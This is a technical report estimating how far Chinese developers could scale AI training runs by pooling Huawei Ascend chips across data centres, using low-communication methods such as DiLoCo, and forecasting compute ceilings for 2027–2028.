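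In China the problem is that the chips are scattered. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper on training across regions (Purple Mountain Laboratories, 2025), gives three reasons. Export controls keep the best foreign chips scarce, and those that arrive come through many sales channels. Chinese designers sell many incompatible types of chip. Local governments build AI centres as public infrastructure, which spreads the chips over many cities. Connecting existing sites would let a developer use these chips together without moving them.

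### How much data crosses between sites

With data parallelism, the sites have to exchange gradients. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of LongCat-2.0, has 3.2 TB (25.6 trillion bits) of gradients in 16-bit form. Sending them once over a link of 1 terabit per second (Tbit/s) takes about 26 seconds. Two sites can complete an exchange in that time because they can send in both directions at once. If N sites form a ring, each link carries 2(N − 1)/N times as much, so an exchange among eight sites would take about 45 seconds.

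A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 1,000 km between sites adds 5 milliseconds each way. This delay is negligible for one exchange per step, but tensor and expert parallelism need about four exchanges in every layer, counting the forward and backward passes. In a model with 60 layers, 240 exchanges would add at least 1.2 seconds of waiting to each micro-batch. Developers therefore have to keep tensor and expert parallelism within a site. Pipeline parallelism works better over long distances because data cross between sites only where one site's layers end and the other's begin.

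Whether a link is fast enough depends on how long a training step takes. Suppose two sites jointly train a model with 48 billion active parameters, each using 50,000 Ascend 910Cs at 25% MFU. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that Epoch AI reports DeepSeek used for V3, they would finish a step in about one second. The table assumes that each layer's output is 8,000 16-bit values per token.

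| Method | Data per step, each way | Link speed needed for one-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 1.0 TB | 8 Tbit/s |
| Data parallelism, exchange at every step | 3.2 TB | 26 Tbit/s |
| Local updates, exchange every 24 steps | 0.13 TB on average | 1.1 Tbit/s |
| Local updates, compressed to 4 bits | 0.03 TB on average | 0.3 Tbit/s |

Mixture-of-experts models make data parallelism between sites much harder, because the sites must exchange gradients for all the parameters, not just the active ones. A dense model with 48 billion parameters would need the same computation per token but have only 96 GB of gradients, a thirty-third as much.

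### Synchronising at every step

In synchronous data parallelism, each site receives a share of the batch in proportion to its speed. Its chips calculate their gradients and add them up within the site. The sites then exchange their totals, and each applies the same update to its copy of the model. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as on a single cluster, so the method slows training but does not make the model worse.

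The sites can do much of the exchange during computation. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer, so a site can send that layer's gradients while it computes those for earlier layers. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of a step, so completing the whole exchange in the example during that time would require a link of about 38 Tbit/s.

A larger batch would make each step longer and allow a slower link. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that the largest useful batch grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Scaling its estimate to 35 trillion tokens of training data gives a batch of about 145 million tokens, which would lower the required speed to about 17 Tbit/s.

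Links this fast are affordable. According to Epoch AI, one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or 51.2 Tbit/s. Laying fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre in the United States, or $53 million for 1,000 km. By comparison, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost about $1.8 billion at the price reported in September 2026.

Epoch AI analysed a much larger case, in which 23 American sites on a 4,800 km network would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each exchange would take 0.22 seconds and each step 4.8 seconds. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

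Pipeline parallelism would need less bandwidth, but the site holding the later layers would have to wait for the first batch of text to reach it, and neither site could continue alone. *CrossPipe*, by Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, describes software that schedules work around the delay and bandwidth between sites. It can also exchange gradients while the pipeline is calculating. In any synchronous method, though, a failure at one site soon stops the others.

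### Synchronising only every so many steps

Local-update training lets each site train on its own for a while before exchanging results with the others. The best-known version is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a variant of methods from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

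DiLoCo repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different text for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. An outer optimiser uses the average to update θ, and every site continues from the new version.

With M sites, the average difference is:

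Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ old − θ site)

The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient. It usually adds Nesterov momentum, which keeps part of the previous updates' direction:

v new = μ × v old + Δ

θ new = θ old − η × (Δ + μ × v new)

Here η sets the size of the update and μ sets how much of the earlier direction remains. If η is 1 and μ is 0, the new model is the average of the sites' models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum gives much better models than simple averaging.

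The original method divides the total traffic by H but still sends the whole model at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times. Douillard and colleagues use 24 fragments and synchronise each one every 24 steps, so they send one fragment per step. The chips keep training during the transfer, which can take up to two steps.

Compressing the differences from 16 bits to 4 cuts the traffic between sites further. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, this raised the validation loss (the error on text outside the training data) by only 0.09%, while compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

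Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. Douillard and colleagues removed this wait by adding a central "syncer", a program that runs on ordinary processors and collects the fragments. The syncer can continue once a minimum number of sites have reported, and it uses spare time to wait briefly for more. Sites that have processed more text get more weight in the average. A site that fails can later copy the current model from another site and rejoin.

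### How well local updates work

Google found little loss of quality in its tests. The table compares ordinary data parallelism with Decoupled DiLoCo on eight groups of chips, without simulated failures. The scores are averages over seven text benchmarks, and the FLOP totals come from the short formula.

| Model | Training tokens | FLOP | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
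| 2 billion parameters, dense | 1.3 trillion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| 5 billion parameters, dense | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10^22 | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 2.8 billion active parameters, mixture-of-experts | 170 billion | 2.9 × 10^21 | 68.4 | 67.9 |

Results on individual tests varied more. After fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinary model on a general knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8). Quality also fell slightly with 16 groups of chips, at least in a small model trained on little text.

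Longer intervals between synchronisations seem to reduce model quality more. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With synchronisation every 512 steps, DiLoCo's perplexity was 5–7% higher than that of ordinary training. At 128 steps, it was 4% higher on two machines but 2% lower on four. The reported traffic for two machines at 128 steps was 94 GB, compared with 200,000 GB for ordinary training. Synchronising every 128 steps would be expected to cut traffic by a factor of only about 128, so the two totals probably count traffic differently.

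*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of only 2–5 Gbit/s. Training ran about as fast as in one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation over the same links. The paper calls the comparison with conventional synchronisation "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth.

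Scale is the main uncertainty. The largest run in the table used about 1/340 of LongCat-2.0's compute, and the mixture-of-experts run used about 1/3,500. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models and datasets grew, but a developer that used it for a run of 10^25 FLOP would be extrapolating from much smaller runs.

Local updates could help an Ascend run even if bandwidth were plentiful, because a failure would stop only one site. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, Google's system with eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The earlier estimates for Ascends with 15-minute restarts imply that splitting a cluster of 250,000 chips into five independent sites would raise the share of time spent on useful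 work from 32% to about 70%.

### China's computing hubs

China began a national programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022 to move data processing from the crowded east to regions with cheaper land and electricity. Three of its eight hubs are in the east, around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta. The other five are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the Chengdu–Chongqing area.

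The hubs include the largest known sites that probably contain Ascend chips. Huawei's Horinger campus and VNET's Ulanqab campus are both in the Inner Mongolia hub, roughly 130 km apart. Huawei's Wuhu campus, in the Yangtze hub, is about 1,200 km from Horinger. The hubs also run ordinary cloud services, so their total server count is a poor guide to how many chips a training run could use.

A new research network connects some of these regions. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) reports that the Future Network Test Facility joins 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre. Bork's *China tests CENI, its new data highway* calls the network CENI and describes it as a way to bring computing power from western data centres to the east. The network is deterministic, meaning it reserves capacity so that data arrive within a predictable time.

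The network's best-documented transfer was much slower than a large training run would need. It moved 72 TB of data from a radio telescope in 1.6 hours, according to China Daily, an average of 100 Gbit/s. At that rate, one exchange of gradients for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take more than four minutes. The transfer may not have used the network's full capacity, but Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* describes the network as experimental, not a commercial service for AI developers.

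Government plans for the hubs are mostly about sending whole jobs to wherever chips are free. The action plan *算力互联互通行动计划* calls for common standards and for linking leading companies' public computing resources by 2026, and for basic nationwide coverage by 2028. An official quoted by China Daily (2026) said the national network "ensures that every computing task finds the most suitable lane".

Such a network suits small jobs. Purple Mountain Laboratories expects its typical customer to be a company that needs a few dozen chips for about three days to adapt an existing model. It says developers of large general models would rather have all their chips in one building, and otherwise choose at most three sites, preferably in the same city and with the same type of chip.

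### Chinese long-distance trials

China Telecom has run the largest Chinese tests with published details. In the first, it trained a 175-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's design on 1,024 GPUs connected by 120 km of fibre. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* reports that training ran at more than 95% of single-site speed. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from China Telecom and Huawei, reports a 3% loss of speed with the same number of GPUs over the same distance, so it may describe the same cluster.

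A later test used 500 km of fibre between Beijing and Tianjin. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports that a model with 177 billion parameters trained at 97–99% of single-site speed. The fibre formed a loop, so the sites were much less than 500 km apart, but the signals still travelled the full distance.

Purple Mountain Laboratories tested a longer connection with far fewer chips. It trained a 101-billion-parameter model on 24 Nvidia H20s, a slower chip designed for China. The chips were split between Qingyang and Hangzhou, connected by more than 2,000 km of fibre.

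| Trial | Fibre length | Chips | Parameters | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 120 km | 1,024 GPUs | 175 billion | over 95% |
| China Telecom | 500 km | 1,024 GPUs | 177 billion | 97–99% |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories, basic settings | over 2,000 km | 24 H20s | 101 billion | 89% |
| Same, with communication overlapped | over 2,000 km | 24 H20s | 101 billion | 94% |
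| Same, with a larger batch but no overlap | over 2,000 km | 24 H20s | 101 billion | 98% |

All of these appear to be short speed tests. None of the reports describes a finished model or gives the length of a complete training run. The reports on the China Telecom trials refer only to "GPUs" and don't name the maker, so the trials are not evidence that Ascends can work together over long distances.

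High efficiency was also easier to reach in these tests than it would be in a record-size run. If China Telecom's GPUs each did 120 TFLOP/s of useful work on batches of 3.2 million tokens, the original GPT-3's batch size, a step would have taken about 27 seconds. The 500 km link carried 3.2 Tbit/s and could exchange all the gradients in 0.9 seconds, so the sites would have lost only about 3% of their time even if the GPUs sat idle during each exchange. In the earlier example with 100,000 Ascends, each step would take one second and the exchange after it would take 8 seconds over the same link.

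The tests with H20s divided the model into pipeline stages, so no gradients passed between cities, but they do show how much other traffic can slow training. Competing traffic on the link raised the time per step from 68 to 171 seconds. Reserving capacity for the training job brought it back down to 70 seconds.

The 98% result is probably the source of a better-known claim by Liu Yunjie, who leads the Future Network Test Facility, that computing pooled over 2,000 km could be 98% as efficient as a single data centre. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, Liu also said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on the network would need more than 500,000 steps of about 16 seconds each. Such a run would take three months, so Liu was probably projecting from a short test.

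Purple Mountain Laboratories mentions a trial across 1,500 km by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom that mixed different chips, but notes that few details of such projects are public.

### Multi-site training in the United States

American laboratories have trained real models across several sites. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings with synchronous data parallelism. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* says Google has also trained models across more than one campus. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says the first Gemini model used multiple data centres, although the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear.

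Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart, in what Epoch AI describes as a test. Microsoft is planning a network to train models across several regions and has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, according to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, quoted by Transformer.

Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a 57.6 Tbit/s link between two US data centres 300 km apart. That is 18 times as fast as China Telecom's 500 km link and would be enough for the two-site example, even if the sites exchanged data at every training step. The difference is probably due more to investment than to technology, since China Telecom already uses 800 Gbit/s channels, as does Epoch AI's design.

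### Mixing different chips

A pool that included every large site in China would contain several brands of chip. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reports that a site in Zhengzhou has 60,000 Chinese accelerators but does not name their maker. If the chips are not Ascends, a developer could not simply add them to an Ascend run.

Different brands of chip use different software and number formats. They also run at different speeds, so in synchronous training the slower chips hold up the faster ones unless the developer gives the faster ones more work.

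Purple Mountain Laboratories mixed brands by adding four Chinese BI150 cards to its 24 H20s. Its software can give each type of chip a different share of the model's layers. With 17% more cards, the larger cluster processed 11% more text per second than the 24 H20s had at a single site. The test shows that two brands can share a training job, but it is weak evidence of how a cluster with tens of thousands of cards would perform.

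Local updates are simpler, because each site can use one brand internally and exchange only parameters with the others. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, before they added further variation. Waiting for every group reduced useful time to 84%, and the more flexible syncer raised it to 100% with similar benchmark scores. But both generations came from one designer and used the same software, so the closest Chinese equivalent would be a mixture of 910Cs and 950DTs.

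Adding other Chinese brands would help little anyway. Even if a developer could use every chip from the nine other designers in ChinaTalk's count without loss, those chips would add only about 15% to the pool of usable Ascends.

### Generating answers for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than pre-training, because independent copies of the model can generate most of the rollouts (attempts at a task) and only the chips that update the parameters have to synchronise closely. A 1.6-trillion-parameter model fits easily in the memory of one CloudMatrix 384, so even a small site could run a complete copy.

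The sites also exchange much less data. Cunningham estimates how much text 16,000 Ascends could process with the larger DeepSeek V4 model, and sending all of it at 4 bytes per token would take less than 2 Gbit/s. The training site must also send out new parameters from time to time, but a 3.2 TB copy would take about four minutes at 100 Gbit/s, and the other sites could keep working with the old version until it arrived.

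*TeleChat to Xing4* describes how China Telecom already generates answers on one group of Ascend chips while another group updates the model. If the parameters change before a long task finishes, the system can resume the task with the new version. It records which version produced each part so that the training software can allow for the difference. The same approach could work between cities, although the paper does not describe a test over long distances.

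Mixing chip brands is also less of a problem, since each copy can run on a single brand. The developer would still have to check that the different brands calculate nearly the same probabilities for each token, because the training software uses these probabilities to calculate changes to the model.

A Chinese developer that spent as large a share of its chip-time on reinforcement learning as Beam's developer did could move most of that work to smaller sites, including ones too slow or too poorly connected to help with pre-training. That could free its best cluster for pre-training.

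### How much pooling could add

The next table estimates the combined computing speed of the largest known sites. It uses the earlier estimates for Ulanqab and for Horinger's working buildings, and assumes that Wuhu is as large as Horinger, that all three sites use Ascends, and that training across sites reduces the speed by 5%. A 5% loss is in line with the Chinese trials but optimistic for a run this large, and keeping it that low requires either very fast links or local updates.

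| Sites | H100-equivalents | After 5% loss | Compared with Ulanqab alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 123,000 | – | 1.0 |
| Horinger and Wuhu | 162,000 | 154,000 | 1.3 |
| Horinger and Ulanqab | 204,000 | 194,000 | 1.6 |
| All three | 285,000 | 271,000 | 2.2 |

Pooling could therefore roughly double the largest run a single site could support. Horinger and Ulanqab are about 120 km apart, the same distance as in China Telecom's test, so distance would be a minor problem. Ownership would be a bigger one, because ByteDance may own the chips in Ulanqab. Huawei could combine Horinger and Wuhu without asking another chip owner, but it would have to move its cloud customers elsewhere. If the chips in Ulanqab turn out to be Nvidia's, Horinger and Wuhu would also form the largest Ascend pool, with about 1.9 times Horinger's capacity.

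The gain could be greater for a developer whose chips are spread over several buildings. A leading developer might have 90,000–140,000 910Cs for research and development, and joining them would allow a run about two to three times as large as one on a 50,000-chip cluster.

Sharing a run among data centres does not add to China's supply of chips. The three sites already hold about a fifth of the computing speed of all usable Ascends, and any chip used for the run is unavailable for serving users or running experiments. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* reaches a similar conclusion about volunteers who train models over ordinary internet connections. Such training is technically feasible at the largest scales and is growing about 20-fold a year, but its developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade to match the leading laboratories.

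## Calculating the largest feasible run

A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the MFU, the goodput share and the running time. The first estimates below use an MFU of 30%, a goodput share of 80% and a run of 100 days. The first two values are somewhat optimistic for a large Ascend cluster, but using the same values throughout makes clusters of different sizes easy to compare. Together they amount to 24 days at full speed:

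0.30 × 0.80 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 2.07 million seconds

Multiplying a cluster's combined peak speed by 2.07 million seconds then gives its training compute.

### Four clusters

| Cluster | Combined 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | Compute, 16-bit (FLOP) | Compute, FP8 at the same MFU (FLOP) | Meaning of "Chinese-made" it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 910Cs | 8,192 × 7.58 × 10^14 = 6.21 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^25 | – | Chinese-designed; Chinese-logic only if SMIC made the dies |
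| 50,000 950DTs | 50,000 × 4.33 × 10^14 = 2.17 × 10^19 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | All-Chinese if CXMT or XMC made the memory; otherwise probably Chinese-logic |
| 240,000 950DTs, all that Epoch AI expected with Chinese HBM in 2026 | 240,000 × 4.33 × 10^14 = 1.04 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 | All-Chinese |
| Huawei's whole 2026 output, 880,000 H100-equivalents | 880,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 8.70 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^27 | – | Chinese-designed |

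Huawei and China Telecom have both trained models on 8,192 Ascends, so the first case doesn't need a larger cluster than developers have already used. At this pace, 8,192 910Cs would match LongCat-2.0's compute in about 78 days.

The last row is approximate because Epoch AI's H100-equivalents mix 16-bit and FP8 speeds. Adding the 16-bit matrix speeds of the 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s gives 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP over the run.

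### Which 950DT?

The table uses 433 TFLOP/s for the 950DT's 16-bit peak, rather than a round 500, because the systems Huawei now lists contain slower versions of the chip. Using 500 TFLOP/s would give 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the second case. Huawei specifies 31.1 PFLOP/s in 16-bit formats for a 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet (1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s), or 486 TFLOP/s per chip. Its eight-chip Atlas 650E server reaches 3.40 PFLOP/s, or 425 TFLOP/s per chip. These per-chip speeds match the 32-core and 28-core versions of the Ascend 950 described in *Ascend 910*.

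Both specifications include the vector units, so the table also gives speeds for the matrix units alone.

| Version | Where it appears | Advertised 16-bit / FP8 (TFLOP/s) | Matrix units only, 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | 50,000 chips, 16-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 cores | Eight-chip server | 425 / 804 | 379 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 32 cores | 64-chip cabinet | 486 / 919 | 433 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 36 cores | Huawei's white paper | 547 / 1,034 | 487 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

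The 32-core version is the best choice for an estimate. Huawei sells the eight-chip server for inference and builds its large training systems from cabinets. The cabinet's chips also have 96 GB of memory each, which is what Epoch AI expects 950DTs made in 2026 to have.

### Does FP8 double the run?

The FP8 column assumes MFU stays at 30% when peak throughput doubles, which is unlikely because only the matrix multiplications run twice as fast.

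In the T-Rex team's profile of 910Cs, the main matrix kernels kept the matrix units a little over 85% busy. At an MFU of 30%, matrix multiplication would therefore take roughly 0.30 ÷ 0.85 = 35% of the time. Doubling its speed would shorten each step by about 18% and raise throughput by about 21%. The 50,000 950DTs would then reach about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well short of 9.0 × 10^25, and their MFU against the FP8 peak would be about 18%.

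The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since 8-bit values also take half the memory and network traffic of 16-bit ones. But without those savings, the chips would need an MFU of about 44% in 16-bit training to reach 30% of the FP8 peak, and the best published result for a mixture-of-experts model on Ascends is 34%. The 950DT might do better, because it has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the 910C. Until somebody publishes a measurement, it seems safer to treat the doubling as an upper limit.

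### Why the two largest cases are not plans

Using Huawei's whole 2026 output in one run would leave no new Ascends for anyone else. Half of those chips would be 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poor at training. The 1.5 million chips would draw 1.5 kW each, or more than 2 GW in total, about ten times the IT power of the VNET campus in Ulanqab. If chips failed at the same rate as in Meta's Llama 3 run, one would fail every two minutes, so a cluster that took 15 minutes to restart would hardly train at all. The figure of 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP is therefore an arithmetic upper bound on what one year's chips could do in 100 days, not an estimate of what a developer could organise.

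The 240,000 950DTs are less far-fetched but still out of reach in early 2027. The Atlas 650E server draws up to 14.5 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip, so 240,000 chips would need about 430 MW, nearly twice what Ulanqab has. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 chips also looks too high, and DeepSeek's planned inference site alone would use two-thirds of them. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the site's timing depends on how many chips Huawei can produce.

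Installation adds a further delay, for which Cottier and Bye allow four months. A 950DT sold in December 2026 would therefore come into use in April 2027, and a 100-day run that started then would finish in August. A run that starts in January 2027 has to use chips sold by about September 2026, so its fast training chips would have to be 910Cs.

### An estimate for early 2027

The next table gives low, central and high inputs for a run on 910Cs that starts in early 2027.

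| Factor | Low | Central | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910Cs | 50,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 | One building at Horinger; its three working buildings; the Ulanqab campus, if its chips are 910Cs |
| Peak (TFLOP/s) | 706 | 758 | 758 | Dies with 24 working cores; dies with 25 |
| MFU | 15% | 25% | 34% | Larger clusters may do worse than those tested; middle of the range expected for sparse models; best published sparse result |
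| Goodput share | 40% | 60% | 90% | Cunningham's low value; slightly better than 15-minute restarts allow; recovery in 2.5 minutes |
| Days | 60 | 100 | 180 | About the longest likely duration for LongCat-2.0; baseline; the point where longer runs stop adding much value |

With the central values:

100,000 × 7.58 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 8.64 million seconds = 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The central estimate is therefore about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the demonstrated level.

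Any Chinese developer would struggle to assemble a cluster of 100,000 910Cs. According to *Ascend 910*, Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 systems that each join up to 384 910Cs. If full, these systems would contain at least 384,000 chips. Cottier and Bye count 907,000 910Cs sold by the end of March, and the rest may be in smaller servers, which suit large mixture-of-experts models less well. The run would need about 260 of the large systems, roughly a quarter of those deployed, and their owners would have to move other work elsewhere for more than three months.

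The developer would also need a reason to use so much compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP could train a model with about 480 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens. That is as many tokens as LongCat-2.0 had and ten times as many active parameters, and the model would be expensive to serve. The run could instead train a model with 200 billion active parameters, but that would take 83 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as LongCat-2.0 had.

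Multiplying all the low values gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, hardly more than LongCat-2.0. Multiplying all the high values gives 5.8 × 10^26. Both extremes are unlikely, because every input would have to be at the same end of its range. If the inputs vary independently, a more reasonable range comes from combining the logarithms of their ratios to the central values:

combined ratio = e^√(sum of (ln ratio)²)

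For the low values, the ratios are 2 for chips, 1.07 for peak speed, 1.67 for MFU, 1.5 for goodput and 1.67 for days. These combine to a factor of about 3, and the high values to about 2.5. The ceiling for a run starting in early 2027 is therefore 10^26 FLOP, with a range of 3 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. This range is a judgement because the input ranges are judgements.

### The ceiling under stricter definitions

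The estimate of 10^26 FLOP is for Chinese-designed chips. There are probably enough 910Cs with SMIC dies to build a cluster of 100,000, so the limit for chips with Chinese-made logic could be the same. But nobody outside Huawei could easily tell which chips have SMIC dies, and Huawei has no obvious reason to collect them in one place.

An all-Chinese run would be much smaller. If a developer obtained 50,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, it could perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, assuming an MFU of 25% and a goodput share of 70%. The run would need about a fifth of the Chinese-HBM chips that Epoch AI expected in 2026, and it probably could not start before spring.

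The other route is the 950PR, which has been shipping since early 2026. A cluster of 100,000 could reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at an MFU of 15% and a goodput share of 60%, provided CXMT makes the memory. That MFU is a guess and could be too high, because *Ascend 910* describes a 950PR card that links directly to at most three others, which would be a serious handicap for a large model. About 3 × 10^25 FLOP seems a fair central estimate for an all-Chinese run in the first half of 2027, though the actual figure could fall further below this than rise above it.

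### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so the precision row uses 100,000 950DTs instead.

| Input changed | Range of the input | Result (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000–160,000 | 4.9 × 10^25 – 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.2 |
| Days | 60–180 | 5.9 × 10^25 – 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.0 |
| MFU | 15–34% | 5.9 × 10^25 – 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 |
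| Goodput share | 40–90% | 6.5 × 10^25 – 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.3 |
| Precision, on 950DTs | 16-bit to FP8 at the same MFU | 5.6 × 10^25 – 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.0 |

The number of chips matters less than it appears to, because larger clusters fail more often. With 15-minute restarts and Meta's failure rate, the goodput share falls from 70% on 50,000 chips to 55% on 100,000 and 43% on 160,000. The largest cluster therefore does only about twice as much useful work as the smallest, although it has 3.2 times as many chips. Restarts have to get shorter as chips are added.

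Lengthening the run has no such penalty, and run length is the only input a developer can freely choose. Running the central case for 180 days would bring it to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP without adding chips. However, based on the earlier calculation of a run's value, part of the extra compute would only make up for using older methods.

MFU and goodput affect the estimate about equally, but there is much less public evidence on goodput. Several teams have published MFU for Ascend clusters of up to 8,192 chips. No failure rate is public for any large Ascend run, so one credible figure for time lost on 50,000 chips would narrow the estimate more than another MFU measurement on a few hundred chips.

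### Testing the method against Cunningham's estimate

Cunningham, who writes the newsletter Machine Yearning, published his analysis with Tech Buzz China, another newsletter. He estimates that training Kimi K3, at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would take 49 days on 50,000 950DTs. The second case above reached 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the same number of chips, mostly because the run was longer. His cluster would reach 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

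Cunningham's estimate implies that each chip does an average of 113 TFLOP/s of useful work. A peak of 500 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 30% and a goodput share of 75% give almost exactly his 49 days. He states the MFU, and 75% is the top of the range he considers for productive time on LongCat-2.0. He evidently assumes that the chips run at 16-bit speeds. At the FP8 peak and the same MFU, the run would take about 25 days.

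Replacing these values one by one with the more cautious ones used here for 50,000 chips lengthens the run by half.

| Change | Duration after the change (days) |
|---|---|
| Cunningham's probable inputs | 49 |
| Peak of 433 TFLOP/s instead of 500 | 57 |
| MFU of 25% instead of 30% | 68 |
| Goodput share of 70% instead of 75% | 73 |

The result is still well within his range of 33 to 146 days, which corresponds to an average throughput of 8–33% of a 500 TFLOP/s peak. This agreement supports the method only modestly, because both calculations depend on the same few published MFU figures from Huawei.

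His estimate should also be treated with caution because Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used for K3, so he uses LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion. With that count and K3's 104 billion active parameters, the short formula gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10% below his figure.

He also suggests 27,000 chips for 90 days or 81,000 chips for 30 days. All three options use about 2.4 million chip-days, so he must be assuming that efficiency does not depend on cluster size. With 15-minute restarts, the goodput share would be about 80% on 27,000 chips and 59% on 81,000. The smaller cluster would then finish in about 84 days instead of 90, and the larger one in about 38 instead of 30.

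Cunningham adds that the final run may be a fifth or less of the compute a developer uses on a model. If so, a model with a 49-day final run would need the whole cluster for at least 245 days in total, which fits his view that a developer would need its chips for much of a year. A 100-day run would bring the total to at least 500 days. The central estimate for early 2027 therefore assumes that the developer has other chips, perhaps Nvidia's, for most of its experiments.

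### Huawei's own designs

The same formula can estimate run sizes for Huawei's planned systems from the speeds Huawei publishes. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster would perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at its advertised FP8 speed of 524 × 10^18 FLOP/s, assuming an MFU of 30% and a goodput share of 80%.

*Ascend 910* describes a successor that would join up to 512,000 Ascend 960s in groups of 4,096. Each group can perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s in FP8, so a run on all 125 groups would use about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP under the same assumptions.

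These are limits of the network design, and Huawei does not have enough chips to fill either system soon. Huawei also announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips, but its product page offers only configurations of 64 or 1,024. If 1,024 remains the limit, 50,000 chips would take 49 SuperPoDs instead of seven, and more traffic would have to cross the slower links between them.

### The ceiling in 2027 and 2028

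A cluster of 100,000 910Cs is equivalent to about 77,000 H100s, or 5.5% of the usable Chinese-designed stock in early 2027. The simplest projection assumes the largest cluster keeps this share while the stock grows. Each H100-equivalent adds 1.28 × 10^21 FLOP over a 100-day run with an MFU of 25% and a goodput share of 60%.

The central supply case adds 800,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028. Chips with Chinese HBM account for about 400,000 of these in 2027 and just under a million in 2028. The rest come from Huawei chips with slower memory, assuming Huawei continues to make them at the 2026 rate.

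| Run starts | Usable stock (H100-equivalents) | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Central ceiling (FLOP) | Ceiling with low or high supply (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 1.4 million | 77,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | – |
| End of 2027 | 2.2 million | 121,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.2–2.4 × 10^26 |
| End of 2028 | 3.6 million | 198,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.6–3.8 × 10^26 |

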